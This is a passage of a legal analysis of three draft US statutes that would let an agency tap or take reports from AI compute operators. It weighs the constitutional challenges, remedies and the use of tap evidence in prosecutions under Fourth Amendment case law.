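The motel owners sued in 2003 and won in 2015. An operator cannot wait that long while the agency copies its traffic, so it would ask for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the tap until the case ends. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it would have to show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. A court cannot restore the secrecy of model weights that an agency has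 already copied, which is good evidence of irreparable harm. The government would cite *Winter* too, because the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on naval sonar exercises in that case after finding that the Navy's need to train outweighed the possible harm to whales. The operator would probably still get its injunction because its case on the merits is so strong, but evidence of an imminent attack could change that.

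An injunction might protect only the companies that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone and should give complete relief only to the plaintiffs. That limit would matter less for Draft A than for most laws, because if Amazon, Microsoft and Google sued, an order covering their buildings would also protect the tenants and users whose data passes through them. Smaller operators would need to join the case or bring a class action.

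When a court finds part of a statute invalid, it must also decide whether the rest can stand, a question called severability. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an unconstitutional exception from a ban on automated calls and kept the ban. Courts presume that Congress would want to keep the valid parts of a statute. Removing the tap from Draft A would leave only a definition and a fine, so there is almost nothing to save. A judge also could not repair the draft by adding a warrant procedure, because courts cannot write new words into a statute.

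### Draft B and the need for evidence

A licensee challenging Draft B would argue that frontier training is not a closely regulated industry, and the government would find it hard to win that point without a trial. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of the Kansas kennel case, the Tenth Circuit revived the suit because the complaint itself did not establish that the exception for closely regulated industries applied. Maine won its lobster-boat case without a trial only because the fishermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated.

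The evidence would cover the dangers of frontier training, the other rules that bind licensed sites, and what the device does to the data it takes in. Gathering it could take years, and the taps would probably keep running in the meantime. The lobstermen asked for a preliminary injunction, but according to Frey and colleagues the district court dismissed the request as moot when it dismissed the case. A licensee under Draft B would have a weaker claim of irreparable harm than an operator under Draft A, because the headers and hashes never leave its building and no official can read content without a further step.

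The licensee might also challenge the licence condition itself, arguing that the government cannot make people give up constitutional rights to get a licence. Thompson's lawyers made this argument about lobster permits in the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for certiorari filed to challenge unconstitutional GPS surveillance*. It would probably add little here, because a court would treat the tap as an inspection of a regulated industry, as the First Circuit treated GPS tracking in Maine.

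Under the *Burger* test, the government would emphasise that it examines only 300 of the roughly 131,000 minutes in a quarter, or 0.23 per cent. By the earlier calculation, 300 checks would still probably catch undeclared work totalling about 22 hours in a quarter. The licensee would reply that the device hashes every minute and that the agency could have recorded only the minutes it meant to check. The First Circuit would probably not treat that alternative as decisive, since it let Maine track boats constantly. A stricter court might, but Congress could avoid the problem by having the device discard unsampled traffic.

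The strongest challenge would come from a licensee whose machines also process queries from the public, because the perimeter tap would then hash the messages of people who have no connection with the licensed business. The licensee could not simply assert its users' rights, but it could argue that a search reaching so far beyond its own business has no properly defined scope. It should bring an as-applied challenge and put the facts about its traffic on the record. As Justice Scalia pointed out in *Patel*, a plaintiff who offers no facts leaves the court with only highly abstract grounds for a ruling. A facial challenge would probably fail, because the same tap could be lawful at a site that only trains models.

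Users could try to sue too, and whether they have standing depends on when the search occurs. If it occurs when the device hashes a message, everyone whose prompts cross the link has an injury. If it occurs only when the agency checks an interval, the chance that a user is affected in a given quarter is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{131{,}000}\right)^{300}$$

where *m* is the number of different minutes in which that person sends a message. For someone who sends a single message, the chance is 0.23 per cent, which is nowhere near certain. For someone active in 1,000 different minutes, it is about 90 per cent. A footnote in *Clapper* acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, so a regular user might have standing where an occasional one would not.

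If the licensee with the mixed site wins, the judge could forbid the tap there and leave the taps running at training-only sites. Congress should include a severability clause that keeps the licence, the security standards and the remaining taps in force. A court would probably reach the same result without the clause, but the licensee could argue that Congress would never have wanted a monitoring system that any developer could escape by answering a few public queries. Draft B should prevent such escapes by requiring licensees to route public queries over separate links that the tap does not cover.

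### Draft C and a law on company ownership

The best precedent for Draft C's reports is the Eleventh Circuit's December 2025 ruling on the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to tell the Treasury who owns or controls them. The court upheld the Act against a small-business association's challenge, holding that "a uniform and limited reporting requirement" did not facially violate the Fourth Amendment (Holland & Knight, 2025).

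Draft C could fit that description if every operator above a threshold filed the same short form giving the number of chips, the length of the run and the customer's name. The operator already has these facts, and its tenants would have little claim to keep them from the government after *United States v. Miller*, the bank-records case. But the Eleventh Circuit was considering a facial challenge to a form about ownership, and a company could still bring an as-applied challenge if the agency asked more searching questions.

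The strongest objection to Draft C is that the government could keep adding questions to the form. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, observed that private companies were handing governments more data about individuals than ever in the name of regulatory oversight, as firms such as Uber and Airbnb entered regulated markets. An AI agency might begin by asking for chip counts and later ask what each model was for, what data it was trained on and who was using it. Draft C would become much weaker if operators had to open their tenants' jobs to fill in the form, because they would then be searching on the government's behalf. Congress should list the questions in the statute and state that operators have no duty to investigate.

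Draft C could borrow two provisions from Senator Warner's data-centre bill. One would cancel confidentiality clauses that prevent companies from making the required reports. Draft C would need a similar rule because cloud contracts require secrecy. The other would fine companies up to $50,000 a day for negligent reporting failures and up to $100,000 for knowing ones. Fines of that size would give operators a good reason to sue before the first deadline.

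The ownership case also shows how limited an early victory can be. A district court in Alabama ruled for the association in March 2024, but its order protected only the association and its members. The members numbered more than 65,000 businesses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CTA Update Eleventh Circuit Declares CTA Constitutional*. Other companies had to rely on other lawsuits. The protection ended when the Eleventh Circuit reversed the ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025).

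A challenge to one of Draft C's taps would concern a single warrant. The operator would ask a judge to cancel or narrow it, arguing that the agency had chosen the site unfairly, that the order lasted too long, or that the named links carried other people's messages. The last two arguments draw on *Berger*, the eavesdropping case. If the operator won, the government would lose that one tap, but the statute would remain in force.

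Draft C should require notice to the tenant before installation if that is safe, and otherwise soon afterwards, so that the tenant can join the case.

### Using the findings in a prosecution

Tap records could end up in criminal trials even if Congress intended them only for regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* notes that people's use of AI products generates data that may interest criminal investigators. The usual remedy for an unlawful search is suppression, which bars prosecutors from using the evidence against the person whose rights the search violated. But suppression is far from certain when officials rely on a statute.

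The U.S. Supreme Court case *Illinois v. Krull* (1987) began in July 1981, when a Chicago detective inspected a wrecking yard under a state law that allowed warrantless inspections of licensed car and parts dealers. He found three stolen cars. The next day, in another case, a federal judge held the law unconstitutional because it gave officers too much discretion. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the law's unconstitutionality alone did not require courts to suppress the evidence. The Court reasoned that suppression exists to deter police misconduct, and an officer who reasonably follows a statute has not committed any. Justice O'Connor objected in dissent that the ruling gave legislatures a grace period in which to authorise unconstitutional searches.

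The exception does not apply if the legislature completely abandoned its duty to pass constitutional laws, or if a reasonable officer should have known that the statute was invalid. Draft A is the most likely to fall outside the exception because *Patel* and *Chatrie* make its defects fairly obvious, although a court might hesitate to expect an inspector to second-guess Congress. Prosecutors could rely on *Krull* much more safely under Draft B, at least until a court struck down the taps. Under Draft C, they could make the stronger argument that officials had relied on a judge's warrant. In *Chatrie*, the trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the ruling.

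Officials also have to stay within the statute. After the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Krull*, the Illinois Supreme Court still had to consider whether the detective had gone beyond what the inspection law allowed. An inspector under Draft B who read a developer's files without a warrant or prior review would have the same problem, because the statute would forbid the step that produced the evidence.

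Suppression helps even less outside criminal trials. The Supreme Court has allowed illegally obtained evidence in grand-jury hearings and in a federal civil tax case, so an agency might still use the findings of an unlawful tap to fine a developer or suspend its licence. The Wiretap Act would not exclude those findings either, because its suppression rule covers telephone calls and spoken conversations but not electronic messages. An operator therefore has much more to gain from stopping a tap early than from objecting to its results.

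Defendants also need to know when evidence came from a tap. In *Clapper*, the Court was partly reassured by a rule requiring prosecutors to give notice before they use Section 702 information. But prosecutors gave Hasbajrami that notice only after he had pleaded guilty. All three drafts should require notice before a defendant enters a plea. They should also bar the use of evidence from any tap that broke the statute's rules, in both civil and criminal cases.
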